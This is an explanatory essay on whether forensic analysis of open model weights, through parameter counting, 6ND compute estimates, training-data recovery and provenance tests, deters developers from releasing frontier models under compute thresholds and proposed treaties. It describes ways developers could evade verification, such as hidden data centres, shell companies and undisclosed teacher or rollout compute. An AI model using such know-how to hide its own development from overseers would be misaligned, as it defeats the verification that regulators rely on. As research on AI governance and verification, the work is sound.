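# Does forensic analysis of released weights discourage open release of frontier AI models?

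## Open weights, forensic analysis and the question of deterrence

Forensic analysis of an AI model means inferring from the finished model how its developer made it, such as how much computation the developer used, what data it trained the model on, or which earlier model it started from. This is easiest when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Many developers, including several leading Chinese firms, routinely publish weights. Researchers have proposed international limits on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. Published weights might provide evidence that a developer had breached such a limit, so a developer in breach would have a reason to keep its weights private. It is unclear how strong this reason is compared with the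 benefits of publishing.

### What outsiders can inspect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access to AI models, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. For forensic purposes, most of the differences come down to three cases. Nobody outside the company can use a wholly internal model; the report's example is Google's Flamingo. With an API-only model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, the weights stay on the developer's or host's servers, and customers' software sends requests over a network through an application programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. People often call such models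 "open source", but the term is loose because most developers don't release the training code and data.

Someone who queries a closed model sees only the text it returns. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says that a chat window hides a procedure that may include pre-processing of the input, more than one language model and post-processing of the answer. Users cannot tell how many models were used, and the developer can replace any of them overnight. An API usually allows more experimentation than a chat window, but users still cannot access the weights.

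Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all its parameters, its architecture and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens, the units the model reads). They can compute the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token, and can do this a million times on their own machines without the developer knowing. Outsiders learn about a wholly internal model only what insiders disclose or thieves take, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

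Publication also cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites can take a file down, but copies survive on private disks. They raise the point because of misuse, but it matters just as much for forensics, since a developer that publishes today exposes its model to every method of analysis invented afterwards.

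Some forensic methods already exist. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) traces which models descend from which by comparing patterns in their weights. *WARP* (2026) recovers the approximate mixture of training data from weights, though it was tested on BERT and GPT-2-Small, which are tiny by current standards. Neither method measures training compute.

### Training compute and the limits built on it

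Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardly anyone outside the developer can measure it, so researchers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes the token, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the weights. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses this rule to estimate 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens.

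For mixture-of-experts models, *ÜberWeb* sets N to the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. These are often a small part of the total, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, based on its active parameters. Counting all its parameters would make the estimate twenty times as large.

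An examiner who has the weights can count the parameters exactly. The file does not record D, the number of training tokens, so a forensic estimate of compute depends on either subtler traces or the developer's word. Even when both numbers are known, their product is only a rough estimate of compute. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, labels its own figures as estimates rather than measured totals. Its figure for its own model leaves out reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, in which the model improves by trial and reward), and its figures for other models cover different stages depending on what their developers disclosed. A limit on training compute therefore has to specify which stages count.

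Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a usually larger teacher model, complicates the count further. The student can be small and cheap even when the teacher required an enormous training run, and the developer may publish only the student.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. In early 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security set one at 10²⁶ FLOP for export controls on model weights. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) repeats the usual argument for such thresholds, that compute correlates with capability and risk, that regulators can quantify it early in a model's life, and that outsiders can verify it. The claim about verification is doubtful, at least for an outsider who has only the finished model. The correlation with capability is also loose. *Summary*, a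 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on checking AI treaties, describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy.

### Why a verifier would look at published models

A verifier is the state, agency or international body that checks whether a developer or state has kept to a rule. Most proposals for checking compliance with a compute limit begin with chips and buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods. A state acting as verifier could use five of them on its own: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require the suspected state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. The other two require special chips that report their location or use. The paper also lists ways to evade the methods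 a state can use alone, such as putting the data centre underground, buying through shell companies or using older chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six layers of checks for computing that uses thousands of chips for months. The layers rely on security features inside the chips, external devices attached to them, and information from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

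The ten methods do not include examining published weights, and in the six-layer scheme open-source information of any kind is only a weaker supplement. Examining published weights is attractive because a verifier can download the model without visiting a data centre or getting consent from the developer or its government. A university group or a rival firm could do the same work.

Forensic analysis also starts from the released model rather than the data centre that trained it. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into confirming that declared computing was what the developer said it was and checking that nobody did any undeclared computing. Sensors help little with the second task, because a verifier cannot attach them to a data centre it does not know about. A published model that must have taken far more computation than its developer declared would be evidence of such a data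 centre, even if no satellite had spotted it.

Forensic analysis of published weights has two serious drawbacks: it comes late, and the developer chooses what to publish. Wasil and colleagues want verification to be reliable and to happen before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, but outsiders can examine published weights only once training is over and the model is in use. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones at the start of 2026, but the models most likely to cross a high threshold are still the ones whose weights outsiders are least likely to see.

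### The hypothesis

The hypothesis has three steps. First, because outsiders can examine published weights, publication is risky for any developer that has something to hide or reason to fear a mistaken accusation. Second, this risk leads some developers to withhold a model, serve it only through an API, or release a smaller model distilled from it. Third, the verifier loses the evidence that made examination worthwhile.

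How much forensic analysis discourages a developer from publishing weights depends on how much publication raises the chance that a violation is discovered, compared with serving the model only through an API. Suppose whistleblowers and customs records would expose a given violation with a probability of 30 per cent if the model stayed behind an API, and publication would raise that to 45 per cent. The difference of 15 points is what matters to the decision to publish. Good inspections elsewhere can therefore weaken the incentive to hide weights, because a developer that expects inspectors to catch it anyway has less to lose by publishing.

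A foreign verifier who relied on published weights would depend on developers continuing to release them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a wide range of Chinese developers that release weights, including Baidu, which had earlier kept its models closed. It says the Chinese government's support has played a substantial role in this, but that nothing guarantees the support will last.

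### Deterring violations and deterring release

It is easy to run together three claims about what examination deters, and they have very different implications for a verifier.

Forensic analysis may deter developers from exceeding compute limits. A developer that plans to release its weights, and expects others to examine them, would keep its training run under the limit. This is what a verifier wants, and it doesn't reduce openness. But it happens only if the developer would rather give up the extra compute than give up publishing.

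Forensic analysis may instead deter violators from releasing their weights. A developer could still train above the limit and keep the weights on its own servers, leaving the verifier with one fewer way to find the violation. If the limit was meant to keep dangerous models out of general circulation, this outcome still helps somewhat, since users of an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards by further training, as Tse and colleagues stress. It doesn't help if the limit was meant to stop the training itself.

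Whether forensic analysis leads a developer to comply or to withhold its weights seems to depend mostly on the developer's alternatives. A firm that earns nearly as much through an API can break the rule, keep its weights private and lose little revenue. A firm whose standing or customers depend on open release may instead follow the rule during training because it expects its weights to be examined.

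The remaining claim is that examination deters release by developers who have broken no rule. It could plausibly do so in two ways. An estimate with a wide margin of error could put a compliant model above a threshold. An examiner estimating compute may also discover lawful but valuable or embarrassing details, such as the mix of training data or the earlier model from which the developer started. If compliant developers stop releasing weights for these reasons, the loss brings no benefit. Tse and colleagues list what would be lost: independent audits, safety research that needs direct access to parameters, cheap adaptation to neglected languages, and on-site use with sensitive data that may not leave the premises.

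Their document is also weak evidence against the claim. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and it lists outside checks on developers' statements among the benefits of openness. But the checks it describes concern bugs, biases and behaviour, and a developer can welcome those while still not wanting anyone to estimate its compute.

An outside observer who saw a fall in open releases could not tell whether violators or compliant developers had pulled back, or whether the cause was ordinary business motives. To show that forensic analysis had led a violator to withhold a model, one would need separate evidence of the violation. For a compliant developer, one would need evidence of motive, such as an internal document or a change of policy straight after a forensic finding. If violators withhold their models, the published ones will tend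 to pass, so a run of clean results is weak evidence that developers are complying. The verifier also cannot treat secrecy as proof of a violation while so many firms keep weights private for commercial reasons.

No agreement capping training compute is in force, so no one has observed how developers respond to one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty with FLOP limits but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. Diplomacy between the United States and China has dealt with other matters. In mid-November 2026, a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that week that humans should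 take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The available evidence comes from related disputes over chip export controls, alleged copying of another developer's model, and domestic law. In an export-control case, a developer might want to hide which chips it used and how it got them, and in a copying dispute, whose outputs it trained on. Under a compute treaty, the secret would instead be the total FLOP used in training, and the penalty and the chance of discovery could also be quite different. A developer's response to exposure in the existing disputes is therefore only a partial guide to how it would behave under a treaty.

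## What published weights reveal that an API does not

Published weights are arrays of numbers whose names and dimensions anyone can list, and they come with a short configuration file that software needs to run them. An examiner can use these files to reconstruct the architecture and count the parameters. The main obstacle to estimating training compute is that the files don't include the number of training tokens.

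### Counting parameters

Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, is a useful example because it was available only through an API from its launch on 16 July 2026 until Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot's launch announcement said that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and sent each token through 16 of its 896 experts, but Moonshot did not disclose the number of active parameters before the weights came out. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated 50 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card published with the weights, gives 104 billion.

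The likely source of the error is simple. Sixteen 896ths of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion, so the estimate probably treated the whole model as experts. But every token also passes through attention layers, shared experts and other components that the model always uses. Someone who knows the dimensions can add these up. K3 has 92 layers with experts, and if each expert consists of the usual three matrices, here 3,584 by 3,072, it holds about 33 million parameters:

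all selectable experts: 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion

experts used for one token: 33 million × 16 × 92 ≈ 49 billion

One programmer's reimplementation, also titled *Kimi K3*, puts the total at 2.778 trillion parameters. That leaves about 55 billion outside the selectable experts, nearly all of them used for every token. Adding the 49 billion gives Moonshot's figure of 104 billion. Moonshot could hardly have misstated this figure after releasing the weights, since anyone could repeat the calculation. The correction also doubled any estimate of K3's training compute.

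Outsiders can also track design changes from one release to the next. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* compares K3 with K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. Of the 93 layers, 69 kept the same type of attention (how a model relates each token to earlier ones), while the other 24 switched to a type that covers at most 2,048 selected positions at a time. An API customer might have noticed a difference in speed or price between the two models, but could not have worked out which layers had changed.

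An API can leak a little of a model's architecture. In *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a lecture at the University of Southern California, Finlayson (2026) describes how he and others recovered the final layer of closed models from logits, the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next token. The method works only if the API returns these scores, and it exposes one layer out of dozens.

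### Two models and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An examiner who knows N can therefore estimate how many tokens a model of that size would need to reach a given compute threshold (D = C / 6N). One such threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. EU law imposes duties above that threshold but does not forbid training beyond it. The same calculation would apply to a treaty limit.

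Consider first a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 405 billion of them:

D = 10²⁵ / (6 × 405 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

Training a 405-billion-parameter model on 4.1 trillion tokens would mean using only about ten tokens per parameter, which is very little text for a model that large. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study by the AI company DeepMind, is usually read as showing that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at around 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now use far more than that. *ÜberWeb* lists ten open models from other developers, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer and all trained on at least 9 trillion tokens. A developer could in theory have stopped training a 405-billion-parameter model before 4.1 trillion tokens, but would have wasted most of the model's capacity. An examiner who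 had only the weights could therefore be fairly confident that the model was over the threshold.

With 37 billion active parameters, the sum comes out very differently:

D = 10²⁵ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 45 trillion tokens

The largest training set in the *ÜberWeb* list is the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, so 45 trillion would be high but possible. An examiner also cannot infer the number of training tokens (D) from the number of parameters (N), because the ratio of tokens to parameters in the same list ranges from about 1,900 to about 24,000.

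These are the sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Meta reported training on about 15.6 trillion tokens and DeepSeek on 14.8 trillion, which puts Llama at nearly four times the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 at a third of it. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's earlier model as having 32 billion active parameters, close to DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens disclosed | Estimate from 6ND |
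|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | none on the model card | depends on D |

Both disclosures agree with what an examiner would have guessed. Meta's figure for Llama confirms what an examiner could nearly have concluded from the model's size alone, but the conclusion about DeepSeek-V3 depends almost entirely on DeepSeek's word. If DeepSeek had trained the model on 50 trillion tokens and reported 14.8 trillion, the published files would have had the same dimensions and number of parameters.

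Kimi K3 is the hardest of the four models to place above or below the threshold. If Moonshot used as many training tokens as it did for K2, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 per cent below the threshold. With Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it would be more than twice the threshold. While K3 was available only through an API, outsiders assumed it had 50 billion active parameters. On that assumption, it seemed that K3 would cross the threshold at 33 trillion tokens, so it was probably below. Once the weights were published, it was impossible to tell which side K3 was on. Other sparse models are also approaching the threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 49 billion active parameters. It would cross at about 34 trillion tokens, which is within the range that developers already use.

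The rule itself adds some error because it goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text. This part is small when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width. K3's width is 7,168, so in a conventional model of that width the omission would start to matter as training texts approached 86,000 tokens. Most of K3's attention layers use less compute than conventional ones, which reduces the problem. An examiner with the weights can correct for this sort of error, which is minor compared with the uncertainty from not knowing D.

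### Inferring the number of tokens

A finished model may retain traces of its training. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats weights as data in their own right and argues that they reflect the dynamics of training as well as the task. But the most obvious way to estimate D is from the model's performance. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and this loss falls predictably as developers add parameters and data. The DeepMind researchers trained models with between 70 million and over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and mapped compute to loss. In principle, an examiner could work backwards from such a map by measuring a published model's loss, counting its parameters and solving for D.

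In practice the curve is too flat. In the formula DeepMind fitted to its results, the part of the loss that depends on data is proportional to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Tripling the data from 15 to 45 trillion tokens would cut that part by about a quarter and the total loss by only around 1 per cent.

The map also depends on the developer's data, architecture and methods. Moonshot says that K3's design is about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2's. An examiner who calibrated the curve on K2 and did not know about this gain would overestimate K3's compute by a factor of about 2.5. That error is nearly as large as the gap between DeepSeek-V3's disclosed total and the threshold. An estimate based on benchmark scores would have the same problem, and it would not make publishing weights any riskier, because anyone can already run benchmarks through an API.

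Researchers who estimate the compute behind published models therefore take D, the number of training tokens, from documents rather than from the weights. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of models on the Hugging Face site, multiplies the number of training steps by the tokens processed at each step, using details from model cards, repositories and papers. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, *Limite 1B* assumes the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3, and marks as unverified the larger budgets that some of Alibaba's claims imply. For MiniCPM5 2B, it counts only the trillion tokens of a middle stage and leaves out the earlier pre-training.

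A model's training can also span several releases. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train K2 on text and images together, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The 15.5 trillion tokens in the table cover only the first part of K2.5's training.

There appears to be no published method that recovers total pre-training compute from weights alone, though this is hard to prove in such a young field, and one might yet appear. The estimation methods that Baker and colleagues cite are based on either hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) or hardware use. The weights show some hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, but not how many steps the run lasted. Finlayson, who researches language-model forensics, told his students in April 2026 that it was an open question whether one could infer from an open-weight model how its developer had trained it. He said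 nobody had yet studied how to identify even the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. He suggested testing for one optimiser, Muon, by looking for a statistical regularity it might leave in the weights.

### Recovering training data

Researchers have made more progress in identifying what data a developer used, though mostly for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a general "base" model to a particular purpose. Their methods compare the weights before and after fine-tuning.

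*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning shows the direction in which the fine-tuning data pushed the model. The method searches a large public collection of text for passages that would together push the base model the same way. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to sort news articles into four topics, then let the method choose only from Wikipedia passages. A fresh model trained on 1,000 of the chosen passages sorted 80 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 66 per cent for random passages and 88 per cent for the real data. On a harder task with fourteen categories, the chosen passages gave 60 per cent, random passages 40 per cent and the real data 88 per cent.

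They also tried the method on Llama 3.2 models that they had fine-tuned on web documents. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the chosen text lowered perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) to 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the real data.

The method finds text that has a similar effect to the original training documents, not the documents themselves. In the Llama test, the chosen text was barely closer to the real training text than random text was (a distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331), so its output would be weak evidence that a developer had used a specific forbidden document. The method also requires the examiner to know the optimiser and the number of training steps beforehand, and the number of steps is most of what someone estimating compute needs to find out.

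*WARP* instead aims to estimate proportions, such as how much of the fine-tuning data was sports news. It blends the base and fine-tuned weights in different ratios to create 15 stand-ins for the missing stages of training. For each stand-in, it measures how strongly labelled examples from each category would push the model towards its final state. A small neural network, trained on mixtures that the researchers made, then converts these measurements into proportions.

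They tested this on 40 known mixtures for each of four datasets, with three to ten categories. The average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small. Guessing equal shares for all categories would have given 0.154. The GPT-2 estimates were typically off by about ten percentage points per category, which is better than guessing but far from proof. A simpler version that needs no trained network did only slightly better than the equal guess on GPT-2, with an error of 0.127 at best.

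Neither approach reveals the amount of data, because doubling every category leaves the proportions the same. It is also not obvious how to extend these comparisons to pre-training, which starts from random numbers that developers seldom publish.

### Tracing where a model came from

Accusations of copying usually concern a model's origins, which an examiner can often investigate without the weights. In September 2024, days after the launch of a supposedly new model, Reflection 70B, a user alleged, based on its outputs, that its API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Finlayson recounts the episode in his lecture.

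Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a systematic test in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 prompts, recorded the tokens each model ranked as most likely to come next, and measured how much the lists overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.22 for pairs of models with no documented relationship and 0.39 for a fine-tuned model and its base.

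They then tried to identify the base models of five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1. The test ranked the true base first or second among 33 candidates in all five cases, but first only once. In the other four, the top candidate was a close relative, such as another version of the same base. The test is therefore good at finding a model's family but unreliable at identifying its exact base.

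The overlap score might also wrongly suggest copying between two firms that had independently trained on much the same public text. The highest average overlap in the calibration, 0.48, was between models from the Pythia research project that shared training data but no weights. The score also does not measure how long training lasted. After Wu and colleagues subtracted the overlap due to common vocabulary, the score for two Pythia models reached 0.25 within the first 1 per cent of training and 0.43 at about 6 per cent, then fell to 0.34 by the end.

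The main version of the test uses the model's internal states, which only someone with the weights can see, but the test worked at least as well with the final outputs. With full outputs, a pair of models from the same lineage had a 90 per cent chance of scoring higher than an unrelated pair. With only the five most likely tokens, the chance was 87 per cent. An API that returns those five tokens would be enough to run the test if it also let users send plain text without chat formatting, as the researchers did.

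In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues developed a more conclusive test for cases where the original developer is investigating. Language models memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. Suppose a developer shuffled its training data at random and recorded the order. If a rival's model assigns higher probabilities to the later examples, the rival has probably built on the developer's model, since an independent model's probabilities would be unrelated to that order. The developer can also calculate exactly how likely such a pattern would be by chance.

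In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that probability was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The investigator only has to query the suspect model. Even a few hundred tokens of the suspect's text can be enough if the original developer repeats the last stage of its training on reshuffled data for comparison.

The researchers designed this test for a different purpose, but a verifier might be able to adapt it to compute limits by requiring developers to hand over the order of their training data and checking that the model reflects it. A match would support a developer's declaration that it had used those data, but would not rule out further data the developer left out.

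### Compute that the finished model does not account for

Even a perfect estimate of 6ND would cover only the run that produced the published model, and the developer may have used a good deal of compute elsewhere. K3's architecture, for example, is a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot had released the year before. Nobody can tell from K3's weights how many other designs Moonshot tried and abandoned. If a treaty banned any run above a limit, a developer could exceed the limit, dislike the resulting model and delete it, leaving no weights to examine.

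Reinforcement learning is also difficult to reconstruct, because each rollout, or attempt at a task, uses compute whether or not the model learns much from it. genaiassembling reports that during K3's training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers for the model to work in. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. If each sandbox had hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens, the attempts alone would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The 100,000-token length is hypothetical. The real length could be much shorter or longer, and the weights would not reveal it.

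The same newsletter describes how Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three areas of skill at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into K3, the single model it released. Someone who downloads K3 gets the student but none of the teachers. If the teachers all began from the same base model, as seems likely, the hidden compute is mainly what Moonshot used for their separate reinforcement learning. An examiner cannot measure that compute from the student, whether or not a rule counts teacher compute towards the limit.

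Weights also do not show with any certainty which chips the developer used. A model's number format can hint at the intended hardware, but Moonshot says it chose the four-bit format of K3's published weights to suit a broad range of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* relied on Moonshot's own disclosures to link K3 to export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed second supplier. The American allegations about DeepSeek's chips likewise need evidence from outside the model.

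### The extra chance of discovery for each kind of violation

Nobody has measured how much more likely discovery becomes when a developer releases a model's weights instead of offering only API access, so the ratings below are rough judgements based on what existing methods can do.

| Violation | Evidence available through an API | What the weights add | Extra chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
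| Undeclared compute in a large dense model | Performance, price, speed | The exact size, which may settle the matter | High |
| Undeclared compute in a sparse model | Performance, price, speed | The active parameters, but not the tokens | Low |
| Undeclared compute in teachers, rollouts or abandoned runs | Very little | Very little | Close to zero |
| Use of export-controlled chips | Almost nothing | At most a hint from the number format | Close to zero |
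| Hidden reuse of another developer's weights | Comparison of outputs; tests based on training order | Direct comparison of parameters | Moderate |
| Training on another model's outputs without permission | Similar outputs; the teacher's request logs | Very little | Low |
| Use of forbidden training data | Tests on individual passages | Exact probabilities; rough proportions for fine-tuning | Low to moderate |

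The high rating for dense models matters less than it seems, because a developer with something to hide is unlikely to publish a dense model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the largest open-weight models, are both sparse. With a model of K3's size, a developer could declare 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.3 × 10²⁵. These figures correspond to training on about 14 and 21 trillion tokens, and no known method can distinguish the two from the weights. Publication could still expose a false declaration indirectly. An examiner who finds that a model has twice as many active parameters as expected has a reason to ask for training records, which the developer might have to provide under an agreement with inspections.

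If a developer has kept a record of its training order, it can test through an API whether another model secretly reuses its weights, so publication adds fairly little to what it can find out. A journalist or a university group has no such record, but if both models are open, either could compare the parameters directly, as *Who Built This Model?* does. Publication therefore mainly increases the number of people who could discover the reuse.

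The firm that runs the teacher model often holds the most useful records of unauthorised distillation, since it can see who sent it millions of requests. Finlayson also points to research showing that a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text, can carry over into the outputs of a student model trained on that text. Keeping the student behind an API therefore gives its developer little protection against detection in such cases.

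It is harder to say how much weights reveal about whether a model was trained on forbidden data. With the weights, an examiner can measure exactly how well the model predicts a given document and compute the gradients, which show how training on the document would change the model. But as Finlayson points out, a well-trained model predicts all plausible text well, including text it was never trained on. Access to the weights makes the measurement more precise, but a good prediction still doesn't show that the document was in the training data.

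## What a forensic finding could cost a developer

Evidence from a model's weights deters a developer only if some authority is able and willing to act on it. No law in force caps training compute, and bans on large training runs exist only in proposals, such as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But several laws impose duties on developers who train models above a compute threshold, or restrict who may supply them with chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy American technology.

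| Regime | What triggers a duty or penalty | Does publishing the weights change the duty? | Who could act on forensic evidence | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Lighter duties below the threshold, no difference above it | European Commission | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
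| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US chip export controls | Supplying advanced chips, or large-scale remote access to them, to Chinese firms | No | BIS and federal prosecutors | Fines and prison, mainly for suppliers |
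| US Entity List | A judgement that a company threatens US security or foreign policy | No | A committee of US government departments | Loss of access to American technology |
| China's draft export controls | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Probably, as publication may count as an export | Ministry of Commerce | Refusal of a licence |
| MIRI draft agreement | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | No | Member states | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of the project |

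### Duties above a compute threshold

A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open-weight and API-only models. The developer may argue that its model is less risky than the threshold implies. The Commission may also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

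The AI Act's open-source exemption covers only models without systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model under a free and open-source licence must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but it does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers keep for regulators. That documentation includes the model's training compute, which would show whether the model qualifies for the exemption. The lack of a documented figure could matter for a model as close to the compute threshold as Kimi K3.

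The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a model that seems to have crossed the threshold, and an outside examiner's finding would probably reach the Commission through the panel. The finding would only have to be good enough to justify requesting the training records, which would be much better evidence than the weights.

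Moving the model behind an API would not protect its developer from such a request. A developer above the threshold can also avoid a fine by notifying the Commission and carrying out its duties. Hiding the run would therefore save it only the cost of compliance, which seems a weak reason to give up an open release, especially for a large company. The maximum fine is 30 per cent of annual turnover for a firm with a turnover of €50 million, but 3 per cent for firms with €500 million or more. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's K2, but not for K3, which was released later.

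California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The fines are small compared with the cost of training. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. California's maximum fine for a violation would be less than 1 per cent of that.

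At the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, published weights are more likely to clear a developer than to incriminate it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶, more than four times as many as Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Moonshot could use this calculation to rebut an accusation based only on K3's performance, but it would still have to account for the compute used in reinforcement learning.

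### Export controls on published weights

Export controls on weights have sometimes favoured publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 brought the weights of some advanced closed models under export control but excluded published weights. A developer could have escaped the control by publishing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

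The US government has since restricted hosted models without that rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this kind of control with open release, after which a developer can no longer control who has the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

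The Commission would face the same difficulty if it ordered the withdrawal of an open-weight model. Publishing weights therefore makes some violations easier to discover but some orders harder to enforce. A developer that mainly fears losing its product might even prefer to publish.

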